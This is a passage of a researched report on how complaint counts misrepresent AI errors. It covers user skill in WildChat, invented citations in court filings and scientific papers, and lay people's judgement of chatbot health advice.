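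The researchers give two explanations for the result, that software is easy to verify and that experts dominate it. The tagging rules count sending back an error message as an explicit correction, and a beginner can do that as easily as an expert. The result is therefore good evidence that complaints over-represent checkable errors, but weaker evidence that they over-represent experts. The researchers also warn that their score can exaggerate small differences. When they used plain proportions instead, the pattern was the same but the contrasts were weaker.

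### Putting the same requests to newer models

WildChat's answers came from long-outdated models. To see whether the pattern would last, the researchers replaced the old answers with answers from three leading 2026 models and labelled the results. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is more informative than either rate, because the starting rate is well below the 63% for the full collection.

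The rerun is good evidence that newer models fail less often, but it can't show how users would have reacted to the remaining failures, because the people who wrote these requests never saw the new answers. If complaints fell in proportion to failures, a drop in complaints would still indicate that a product was improving, even though most failures would draw no complaint. But if the remaining failures are more plausible than the old ones, complaints could fall faster than failures, and the improvement would look larger than it was.

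The rerun also gives some reason to be careful about AI judgements. Before the rerun, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 rate whether the problems in the failed conversations would persist with a much more capable model, and it rated 94% as definitely or probably persisting. The failure rate has since fallen by more than three-quarters. A problem can persist while becoming rarer, so the forecast wasn't strictly wrong, but it would have been a poor guide to how many failures to expect.

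### Failures and complaints by users' skill

For the April study, Potts and Sudhof drew 1,000 English conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025. They then removed two unusual groups: 4,335 conversations using a prompt that had gone viral among users of the image generator Midjourney, and 1,654 that seem to come from a bot in a game's group chat. That left 20,969 conversations.

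Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated each conversation at one of four levels of "AI fluency", meaning skill at working with an AI system. It looked for 17 behaviours typical of skilled users, such as refining a request over several rounds, and seven typical of unskilled users, such as passively accepting the assistant's answers. Each conversation was rated separately, so the same person could count as skilled in one and unskilled in another.

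At the highest level, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible. At the lowest level, 24% contained a failure, and 12% of those were visible. A count of complaints would therefore include about 38% of conversations at the highest level and 3% at the lowest.

| Per 100 conversations | Most skilled | Least skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 64 | 24 |
| Visible failure | 38 | 3 |
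| Mixed | 12 | under 1 |
| Invisible failure | 14 | 21 |

The most skilled users had thirteen times as many visible failures as the least skilled, but fewer invisible ones and less than three times as many failures overall. If each group contributed the same number of conversations, the most skilled users would account for 93% of the visible failures but 73% of all failures.

Highly skilled conversations are rare in WildChat, though, so they don't necessarily account for most of its complaints. One skilled conversation yields as many visible failures as 13 unskilled ones. If there were only these two groups, skilled conversations would produce most of the visible failures if they made up more than about 7% of the total.

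### How much harder tasks explain

The main rival explanation is that skilled users complain more because more goes wrong for them. They do attempt harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which again did the scoring, rated their tasks 3.1 on average on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled users. But the gap in failures is much larger than Anthropic's estimates in the previous section would suggest, since college-level tasks there failed only 13% more often than the easiest ones.

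But more failures can explain only part of the gap in complaints. In the formula for expected reports, the thirteenfold gap in visible failures is a 2.7-fold gap in failures multiplied by a 4.9-fold gap in the chance that a failure is visible. Even if harder tasks explained the entire 2.7-fold gap, a skilled user's failure would still be about five times as likely to be visible.

Potts and Sudhof tried to separate these influences with two regressions, which estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. One predicts whether a conversation will succeed, and the other predicts whether a failure will be visible. The estimates are easiest to read as changes in odds, where a 75% chance of success means odds of three to one.

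| Change | Odds of success | Odds that a failure is visible |
|---|---|---|
| One level more skill | up 12% | doubled |
| One point more complexity | down 40% | down 37% |
| One more turn in the conversation | down 21% | up 14% |

Harder tasks fail more often. Starting from the least skilled group's failure rate of 24%, a rise of 1.6 points in complexity would push the rate to about 42%. That is a little under half of the way to 64%, so the rival explanation is partly right. But complexity also makes failures less visible, presumably because it is harder to see what is wrong with long or difficult work. Harder tasks therefore can't explain why skilled users' failures are more visible.

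Conversation length probably explains much of the rest of the gap in failures. The 64% and 24% are the shares of conversations with at least one failure, and a longer conversation has more answers that could fail. If each answer independently had a 24% chance of failing, 24% of one-answer conversations and 67% of four-answer conversations would include a failure. Skilled users may therefore have more failures per conversation without having more per answer.

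Length could also be a result of failure, since a user who complains about a bad answer makes the conversation longer. The regressions can't show whether long conversations cause failures and complaints or the other way round. They also can't cleanly separate skill from complexity, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored both from the same text, and a long, detailed exchange may look both skilled and complex.

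### Skill with AI is not knowledge of the subject

Potts and Sudhof say they did not measure how much users knew about the subject of their conversations. A cardiologist who is new to chatbots and usually accepts the first answer might still spot a wrong drug dose, while a skilled prompter who knows nothing about medicine might leave the same error in place through five drafts. The study shows that complaints over-represent people who engage actively with the assistant. It supports the argument about competence only to the extent that these people also know more about what they are asking or are better at checking the answers.

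The measure of skill also overlaps with the result it is supposed to predict. Passive acceptance was the strongest sign of low skill, and an invisible failure is one the user lets pass without an overt sign. A user who accepts a wrong answer is therefore more likely both to be rated unskilled and to have an invisible failure. This overlap must account for part of both the fivefold gap in visibility and the doubling per level of skill in the regression. A measure taken outside the conversation, such as a test of the user's knowledge, would avoid the problem.

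### Users who notice and say nothing

Users may also notice a bad answer and not complain, so researchers have to ask them about such cases. For *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) paid 107 people to go through their recent ChatGPT conversations and mark the responses that had dissatisfied them, which came to 511. Often the users had done nothing about the problem in the conversation, and when they had tried, 72% of the problems remained unresolved. People who said they knew little about how language models work were more likely to do nothing or to send the same prompt again.

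This suggests another explanation for the least skilled users' silence in WildChat. They may notice more errors than they report because they don't expect a complaint to help. Much of the gap between skilled and unskilled users would then come from how likely they are to report an error they notice, rather than how likely they are to notice it. Complaint counts would be just as lopsided, but teaching people to spot errors would do little to correct this.

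Most of the problems that Kim and colleagues collected are also ones any user can recognise. In the cleaned data, 32% of the marked problems involved ChatGPT misunderstanding what the user wanted, 21% involved shallow or unoriginal content, and 20% involved the format or tone. False or inconsistent information made up 16%, although users rated it the most serious. This roughly fits the detection argument, because people are experts on their own intentions. However, inaccuracy may have been less common than the other problems, and participants couldn't mark errors they hadn't noticed.

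AI models are poor at identifying dissatisfied users from what they write. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used the English conversations from the same collection, in which users had marked the bad responses. They gave GPT-5.1 the user's next message and asked it whether the user was dissatisfied. On a measure where random guessing scores 17.8% and a perfect detector scores 100%, GPT-5.1 scored about 26%. Its score fell to about 20% when they also gave it the assistant's response. The best of the other methods scored about 33%.

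The test included only 147 messages from dissatisfied users, some of them just a word or two long. One user, unhappy with a draft Instagram profile for a watch shop, asked only for it to be shorter. The test didn't include users who left without replying, who would be even harder to identify. So when an AI labeller finds no sign of trouble in a conversation, the user may have been satisfied, believed a wrong answer, or given up asking.

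### Engaged users give the labellers more to find

The labellers, like the users, can miss errors they don't know enough to detect. If an assistant gives the wrong date for a treaty and the user objects, the labeller can see from the objection that something went wrong. If the user accepts the date, the labeller has to know the right one to notice the error. Failures that users point out are therefore easier to count than failures they don't mention.

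Longer conversations give labellers many more such clues. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations from WildChat and a similar collection and marked every message in which the user gave feedback on the previous answer. In later turns, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive. They defined negative feedback broadly, including rewording a request and asking for missing information, even when the user never said that the answer was bad. By that standard, 30 of the 34 second messages from WildChat users contained feedback. The number of failures that count as visible therefore depends heavily on how the researcher defines feedback.

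Liu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o-mini could find the feedback they had marked by hand. With their improved prompt, it found 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and the models that labelled WildChat for the studies of invisible failure are far more capable. But even a model that finds every complaint can miss errors that nobody complained about.

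If the labellers missed many silent errors, the gap in complaints is an even worse guide to the gap in failures. Suppose they found only half of the conversations in which every failure was invisible. Adding the other half would raise the failure rate from 24% to about 45% for the least skilled users, and from 64% to about 78% for the most skilled. The most skilled users' failure rate would then be less than twice that of the least skilled, but their rate of visible failures would still be thirteen times as high.

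Engaged users can also cause false alarms. If someone likes an opening paragraph but asks for two more versions, a labeller may mistake the repeated request for a sign of failure. If a third of the skilled users' visible failures were false alarms like this, the gap would fall from thirteenfold to about ninefold. Finding the true proportion would require competent people to check a random sample of the labels, as discussed in a later section.

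## Invented citations in court filings and scientific papers

When someone asks an AI assistant for a legal precedent or a scientific source, it sometimes invents one, with plausible names, a date and a page number. Researchers have probably counted these inventions more thoroughly than any other AI error, because anyone with access to the right database can check whether a source exists.

Invented citations can also be caught by people other than the user, such as the other side and the judge in court, or reviewers, editors and readers in science. They are therefore a test of how much the user's own competence matters.

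### How a case gets into Charlotin's database

The main count of invented citations in court comes from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who started a public database of "AI hallucination cases" in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material an AI system made up. An accusation alone is not enough. Someone therefore has to notice the error, a judge has to mention it in a decision, and Charlotin or one of his contributors has to find that decision. If a lawyer quietly withdraws a brief after a phone call from the other side, the case is not included.

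Even the last of these steps loses some cases. Lexis and Westlaw, the two main American legal research services, now attach warnings to decisions that discuss suspect citations. In early June 2026, Lexis had flagged 889 decisions and Westlaw 797, while Charlotin's collection had 1,058 American cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The three collections use slightly different definitions but are meant to record much the same thing.

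Of 50 consecutive entries for decisions dated 31 March to 8 April 2026, 42 list something fabricated, nearly always a court case. Another kind of error, misrepresentation, such as an inaccurate description of a real ruling, appears in 23, and false quotations appear in 15. Many entries list more than one kind of error.

About 60% of the American cases in June 2026 involved people representing themselves, and about 40% involved lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) classifies 64% of his British entries as self-represented and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. The lawyers tend to work in small practices. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers.

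The people least able to check a citation account for most of the cases, which seems to weaken the argument that reports over-represent competent users. But nobody knows how many filings each group drafts with AI, and Lee warns that his figures do not establish comparative rates of error. Competent users can also lower this count, as they can with incident databases, because a lawyer who spots an invented case in a draft deletes it.

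Suppose an assistant gives lawyers 1,000 invented cases and self-represented litigants another 1,000. The lawyers remove 900 before filing, and the litigants remove 500. If opponents and judges then catch a fifth of what remains, the database will gain 20 errors by lawyers and 100 by litigants, even though the assistant made the same number of errors for both groups. The database contains only errors that users let through, so it can't show how many they caught.

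### Who finds the fake cases

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that opposing lawyers often find the invented citations, and judges sometimes do. Charlotin's database records who used the AI, which tool they used and what penalty they received, but not who found the error, so it can't show how often lawyers or judges find them.

In a New York trademark case, the opposing lawyers found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with made-up quotations, according to *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association. In a New York mortgage dispute, the lender's lawyers noticed that six cases cited in an appeal brief did not exist. The lawyer who filed the brief then cited more fake cases while defending it, bringing the total to 23. In other cases, judges discovered the fake citations. A magistrate judge in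 New York found that five cases cited in a routine motion did not exist, and complained that he had to research lawyers' misuse of AI instead of deciding the motion.

An opposing lawyer can catch an invented citation without being a better lawyer than the person who filed the brief, because looking up a case takes only a subscription and a few minutes. Opponents have good reason to check, since the other side's argument may collapse if its best precedent turns out to be imaginary, and the court may award them money. Bloomberg Government describes an Illinois case in which a court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered their fake citations.

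In the formula for expected reports, the detection probability depends on everyone who reads the output, and the user may matter least. This may also help explain why self-represented litigants make up so much of the database. Several of those in the 50 entries faced Amazon, Apple or Wells Fargo, which can afford lawyers who check everything. When two people without lawyers argue over a tenancy deposit, an invented case is much more likely to go unnoticed, unless the judge looks it up.

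### Opponents who did not look

Opposing lawyers also miss fake cases. In a California dispute described in ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, a woman's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing to share custody of a dog with her former partner. His lawyer replied without pointing them out, then cited them in a proposed order, which the trial court adopted. The appeal court agreed with the former partner that the trial court had relied on fake cases, but held that he had forfeited the complaint because his own lawyer had put them in the order.

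Two lawyers and a trial court had the training and the tools to discover that these cases were fake. They evidently assumed that a case cited in a legal document existed. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that lawyers may once have double-checked an opponent's citations only if they seemed odd or did not concern a routine point. Under that practice, a plausible fake citation on a routine point would have gone unchecked.

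Some courts now give lawyers a stronger reason to check the other side's citations. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because its lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications. In Minneapolis, a judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, and said lawyers must do a basic check of the cases their opponents cite. If lawyers respond by checking more, reported cases will rise even if the number of invented citations stays the same.

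### Errors that survive a database search

A search can show that a case exists, but not that the brief describes it accurately. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI models can find different kinds of false citation. They took 1,000 passages from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 AI-written summaries of rulings and checked each one by hand.

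The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions. The table shows the share of each kind of error that OpenAI's GPT-5 found. The May figures come from the researchers' summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, and the revised June figures come from the paper.

| Error | What a checker needs | Found, May 2026 | Found, June 2026 |
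|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A search | 100% | over 80% |
| The citation leads to a different case | A search | 97% | over 80% |
| The quotation is wrong | The text of the ruling | 83% | 95% |
| The ruling does not support the claim | The text, and an understanding of it | 84% | 83% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18% | 53% |

GPT-5 did worst on page numbers, although checking them takes no legal skill. Free collections often lack the official page numbers, which for many cases are available only through Westlaw and Lexis. A more capable model would have the same problem. A tenant being sued who has no subscription often can't catch a wrong page number that a lawyer at a large firm could.

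The same is true of invented cases, to a lesser degree. Canada has a free national case database, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that a simple search there is enough to verify a case. Liu and colleagues argue that American courts can't assume this. They also cite rulings in which American courts observed that people without lawyers often don't know AI can make up cases, so it may not occur to them to search.

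GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. In the June results, only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error. It flagged as fake a quarter of the genuine citations missing from CourtListener, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged two-thirds of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was right about 76% of the passages it flagged but found only 63% of the errors. An opponent who uses an AI checker still has to follow up each warning, which is easier with a subscription.

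The difference in how hard invented and misrepresented cases are to detect is probably larger for people than for GPT-5, because a model can read a whole ruling in seconds, while a lawyer may need half an hour. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis give reasonable-sounding answers but often misrepresent the cases they cite. In the lawyer's example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defence under certain conditions, when the case doesn't say that. Other defenders in the study also found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

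A judge may also see a misread ruling as ordinary bad lawyering. Lawyers stretched precedents long before ChatGPT, and a court can reject the argument without asking where it came from. An invented case is harder to explain as an ordinary mistake. Even if judges noticed both kinds of error equally often, they would be more likely to attribute the invented case to AI, so Charlotin would be more likely to record it.

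The 50 entries fit this account. Of the 23 that list a misrepresentation, 18 also list a fabrication. Careless filers may make both kinds of mistake. But a fake case may also prompt the court to check the rest of the filing, and misrepresentations may come to light much less often without one.

Some AI-written filings have no false citations. In *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), litigators Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer describe an opposing brief that cited real cases but made arguments unconnected to the facts on record. In another case, a polished lawsuit alleged that their client had breached a contract, but none of the provisions it quoted were in the contract, as anyone holding it could see. It is much harder to prove that no lawyer had thought about an argument, and Swick and Ganer advise asking for sanctions only where there is a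 clear and provable pattern of carelessness or deception.

### Why the number of cases is falling

The number of cases Charlotin logs has started to fall. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. The most recent figure may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He mainly credits better AI models and tools for the fall.

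He may well be right, though the improvement has not been steady. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% in the oldest models to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Later models could have lowered it again.

But the count would also fall if the errors became harder to notice. Many lawyers now use research tools that retrieve real cases before answering. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which these tools still gave false or misleading answers to 17% to 33% of queries. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law.

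Suppose that filings in one quarter contain 1,000 invented cases, of which courts record 40%, and 1,000 misrepresented ones, of which courts record 5%, for a total of 450 recorded errors. If better tools then turn a quarter of the invented cases into misrepresented ones, courts would record about 363 errors, a fall of 19%, although filings contain as many errors as before. The actual count also fell 19% from the first quarter to the third. The recording rates here are hypothetical, so the example doesn't show that such a shift caused the actual fall, but we can't rule it out from the count alone.

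### No error rate for court filings

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, estimates one documented case for every 41,000 American cases filed since January 2023, based on about 40 million filed cases and the 955 or so in Charlotin's database at the time.

This is weak evidence of how often AI errors get into filings. As Clio points out, the database includes only errors that somebody caught. Many of the 40 million cases also involved no AI use, or no filing that cites precedents. Calculating the error rate would require the number of AI-assisted filings and the number of those that contain a false citation, and both are unknown.

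An audit could supply much of the missing data. Researchers would draw a random sample of recent filings, look up every citation and read the cited rulings, whether or not anyone had complained. Nobody appears to have published such an audit. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson came closest when they ran their AI checker on old briefs and found more than ten citation mistakes that the human authors had missed. But they chose briefs from before 2022 to avoid text written by AI.

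Nobody has checked court citations in bulk, perhaps because of the work and expense involved. The longest brief in one collection cited more than 1,000 authorities, and many rulings are behind a paywall. Scientific references are much easier to check this way because free indexes cover most of the literature.

### Audits of scientific references

Three audits have searched scientific papers for invented references without relying on complaints. The first, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. It defines a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication.

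Most references in these papers have an identifying number that links to a database record. The researchers' software compared each reference with its record and, if they didn't match, searched for the title elsewhere. The researchers then used an AI model and manual checks to remove false alarms such as abbreviated titles. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

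Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the number of AI-invented references statistically, without judging each reference individually. They took 111 million references from three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review) and from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in two large indexes and then in Google Scholar. Some real titles fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes. The share of unmatched titles was fairly stable before ChatGPT but rose sharply from 2023, and they attribute the excess over the old level to AI.

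Zhao and colleagues estimate the share of invented references by subtracting the pre-ChatGPT rate of titles that failed to match from the current rate. If 1% failed before and 1.4% fail now, they estimate that 0.4% of references are invented, but can't identify which ones. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.2% of references in the biology collection to 1.9% in the social science one. Assuming the trend continued, they estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025. These estimates depend on the failure rate staying constant apart from invented references. If authors also began citing more obscure but real sources, the estimates would be too high.

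Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central alone in August 2025, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Topaz and colleagues searched only the open-access part of PubMed Central, but that can't explain most of the difference.

A likelier reason is what each audit could check. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues verified only references with an identifying number, about 97 million of 126 million. An invented reference is probably less likely than a real one to have a working number, so many of the fakes may be among the 28 million references the audit left out. Audits don't depend on complaints, but they can still over-represent the errors that are easiest to confirm.

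The third audit covers NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff checked the references that the software flagged. They found 100 invented references in 53 papers (Ansari, 2026, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*). Three to five experts had reviewed each of those papers.

All three audits look for sources that don't exist, and none measures how often authors cite a real paper for a claim it does not contain. Zhao and colleagues consider that problem more common and harder to detect than invented sources. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the *Lancet* findings the "tip of the iceberg" for the same reason (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

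### How few of these errors led to a correction

At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. About 45 had received a correction, a retraction or some other response. Anyone who counted fabricated references by looking for publishers' notices would therefore have found at most one affected paper in 60.

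Some of the papers had been out for only a few weeks, so their publishers had little time to act. Readers may also have spotted a fake reference and told nobody, or told a journal that did nothing. The 1.6% therefore depends on how often errors are reported and recorded, as well as how often they are noticed. Topaz suggests correcting, rather than retracting, a paper whose one or two fakes are incidental to its main findings. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fakes, but the audit did not assess how many of those fakes were incidental.

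Checks before publication catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues had access to manuscripts that arXiv had rejected, and they estimate that 79% of the invented references in submissions get past its moderators. The moderators do not set out to check references, and probably stop the other 21% because papers with fake references tend to have other faults. Among biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% of the unmatched references remained in the published version.

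In the matched comparison by Zhao and colleagues, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had published 27% to 73% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on similar papers without them, depending on the collection. Authors who know a field's literature may recognise a fake title before they submit the paper, as the argument about competence predicts. But newer researchers may also use AI more, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

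### Why expert reviewers miss invented references

The NeurIPS reviewers knew better than almost anyone that language models make things up. Ansari suggests that they missed the fake citations because the fakes looked plausible. Many combined real researchers' names with invented titles, and some included a working link to an unrelated paper.

A reviewer needs no expertise to find some invented references suspicious. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and included a note that the web address would follow. Another credited an article to John Smith and Jane Doe. Anyone who read the reference list could have noticed these entries. Probably nobody read it, or nobody who did thought them worth mentioning.

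*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers with 94 valid responses. Among the respondents, about 77% of reviewers said they do not thoroughly check references, and 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them. Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, that "most people assume someone is checking".

Reviewers have little to gain from checking references, whereas an opposing lawyer who finds a fake case can win the motion and recover her fees. A paper may have 30 to 50 references, and a reviewer who looks up every one gets no fee or credit and usually finds nothing wrong. If she does find a fake, she has mostly made more work for herself. Xu and colleagues also ran software over 2.2 million references in papers on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 of them, which 16 people spent about a month checking by hand, and only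 739 were invalid.

Better software reduces the work of checking references, but people still have to do some of it. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The most sensitive tool found 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. Someone has to look up each of those 36, and a journal that relies on volunteers will struggle to find anyone to do it.

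People who are competent to detect an error don't report it if they have no reason to look for it, as the pet-dog case showed among lawyers. Assigning someone to check can uncover many more errors. The organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, checked the final versions of papers that expert reviewers had already accepted and found references to non-existent work in more than 100 of them.

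## Health answers and medical translations that the recipient cannot judge

Medical advice is harder to check than the existence of a court case, which anyone with the right database can look up. A woman who asks a chatbot about her headache and blurred vision can then search for those symptoms herself, but she will find both eye strain and stroke, and she still has to decide which fits.

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about a third of American adults said they used AI for health information or advice.

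### Lay ratings of GPT-3's answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how lay people judge medical answers from GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a site where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers and put 44% in a low-accuracy group, which roughly means that most of the physicians doubted each of these answers or thought it wrong.

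Lay participants then rated a mixture of GPT-3's answers and the doctors' replies, without knowing who had written which.

| Answer written by | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' replies. If they had complained about every answer they judged invalid, they would have complained about 19% of the doctors' replies but only 13% of the low-accuracy answers.

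Style may be part of the reason, since participants found the doctors' replies harder to understand, and some of those replies are abrupt and full of typing errors. The physicians' grades are also open to doubt, because the graders knew that a machine had written the answers. Six other physicians rated GPT-3's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. Lay readers may therefore have missed fewer errors than the original grades suggest.

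### Wrong advice from newer chatbots

Lay readers did better in a survey reported in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The researchers had an AI tool write 15 short exchanges about common complaints, five of them with inaccurate advice. They asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, whether each piece of advice was accurate.

| Inaccurate advice about | Judged it inaccurate | Judged it accurate |
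|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 11% |
| A child with a high fever | 71% | 17% |
| A rash | 58% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 27% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 36% |

On average, 58% of participants rejected the inaccurate advice and 23% accepted it. That rejection rate is far higher than the 6% detection probability in the invented example of the health askers. But participants were asked about accuracy after every exchange, which prompts them to look for errors in a way an ordinary chat does not. Some of the errors were also crude. The heartburn advice was to ignore the symptom because heartburn is never dangerous, which many adults will know is untrue. The headache advice attributed the symptoms to eye strain or dehydration, which is often the right explanation for a headache, and more than a third of participants accepted it. The researchers decided which advice was accurate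 without asking a clinician.

Participants also rejected 14% of the accurate advice, which matters because most answers are right. If a chatbot gave 1,000 health answers, 50 of them wrong, and users objected at the survey's rates, they would object to 29 of the wrong answers and about 130 of the right ones, so more than four in five objections would be mistaken. The formula for expected reports leaves out correct answers that users report as wrong, and for health answers that omission could cause a large error.

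People who felt confident about understanding health information did not trust the advice significantly more or less than others. This is at most weak evidence against the argument about competence, since confidence is a poor substitute for knowledge and the researchers did not ask about participants' education or profession.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) compared how lay readers and physicians rated chatbots' medical answers. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians rated the answers on accuracy, potential harm and similar qualities, and ten lay people rated how trustworthy, usable and easy to understand they were. The physicians rated ChatGPT clearly above the other two, while the lay people rated all three about equally. Lay readers tended to trust Gemini's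 answers more when physicians had rated them as more accurate. The physicians found almost no invented facts in any of the answers, so the study is evidence that lay readers miss differences in quality, but not that they miss outright errors.

Physicians can also accept wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who see skin complaints and who each answered 16 questions with help from a language model. The invitation did not mention that the model would sometimes be wrong. As the title indicates, the model made them more accurate overall, but they also relied on some of its false answers.

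### How often newer models are wrong about health

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed 888 answers from four chatbots and judged 5% to 13% of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Those chatbots are now out of date, and newer ones are probably better on many questions. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and 2026. The number of fully accurate answers rose from 53 to 57, but that change could be due to chance. The other four answers in 2026 were partly right but clinically misleading. A patient is less likely to catch such an error than one that makes the whole answer sound odd.

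Progress has been slower on judging how urgently someone needs care. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall than older ones. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health service, underestimated more than half of the emergencies, advising those patients to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department.

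### Right answers that users did not pick out

In the lay studies so far, people judged finished answers, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had people talk to the chatbots. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search.

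When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did about equally well at choosing where to seek care, and most people in each chose wrongly.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, so many of these failures had little to do with noticing errors. In one case, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, all signs of bleeding around the brain. The one who mentioned that the headache came on suddenly got advice to seek emergency care. The other left that out and got advice to lie down in a dark room. That user had no way of knowing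 that the detail mattered, and so had no reason to suspect the advice.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. Participants must therefore have dropped a relevant suggestion in about half or more of the conversations where the chatbot made one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were relevant, so they judged the suggestions hardly better than if they had picked from them at random.

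However, the trial did not ask participants to find mistakes in the chatbot's answers, so it did not measure how likely they were to notice one. Some may have distrusted a suggestion and listed it anyway because they had no better idea. The participants were also healthy people reading about someone else's symptoms, and a real patient might notice that an answer doesn't match what she feels.

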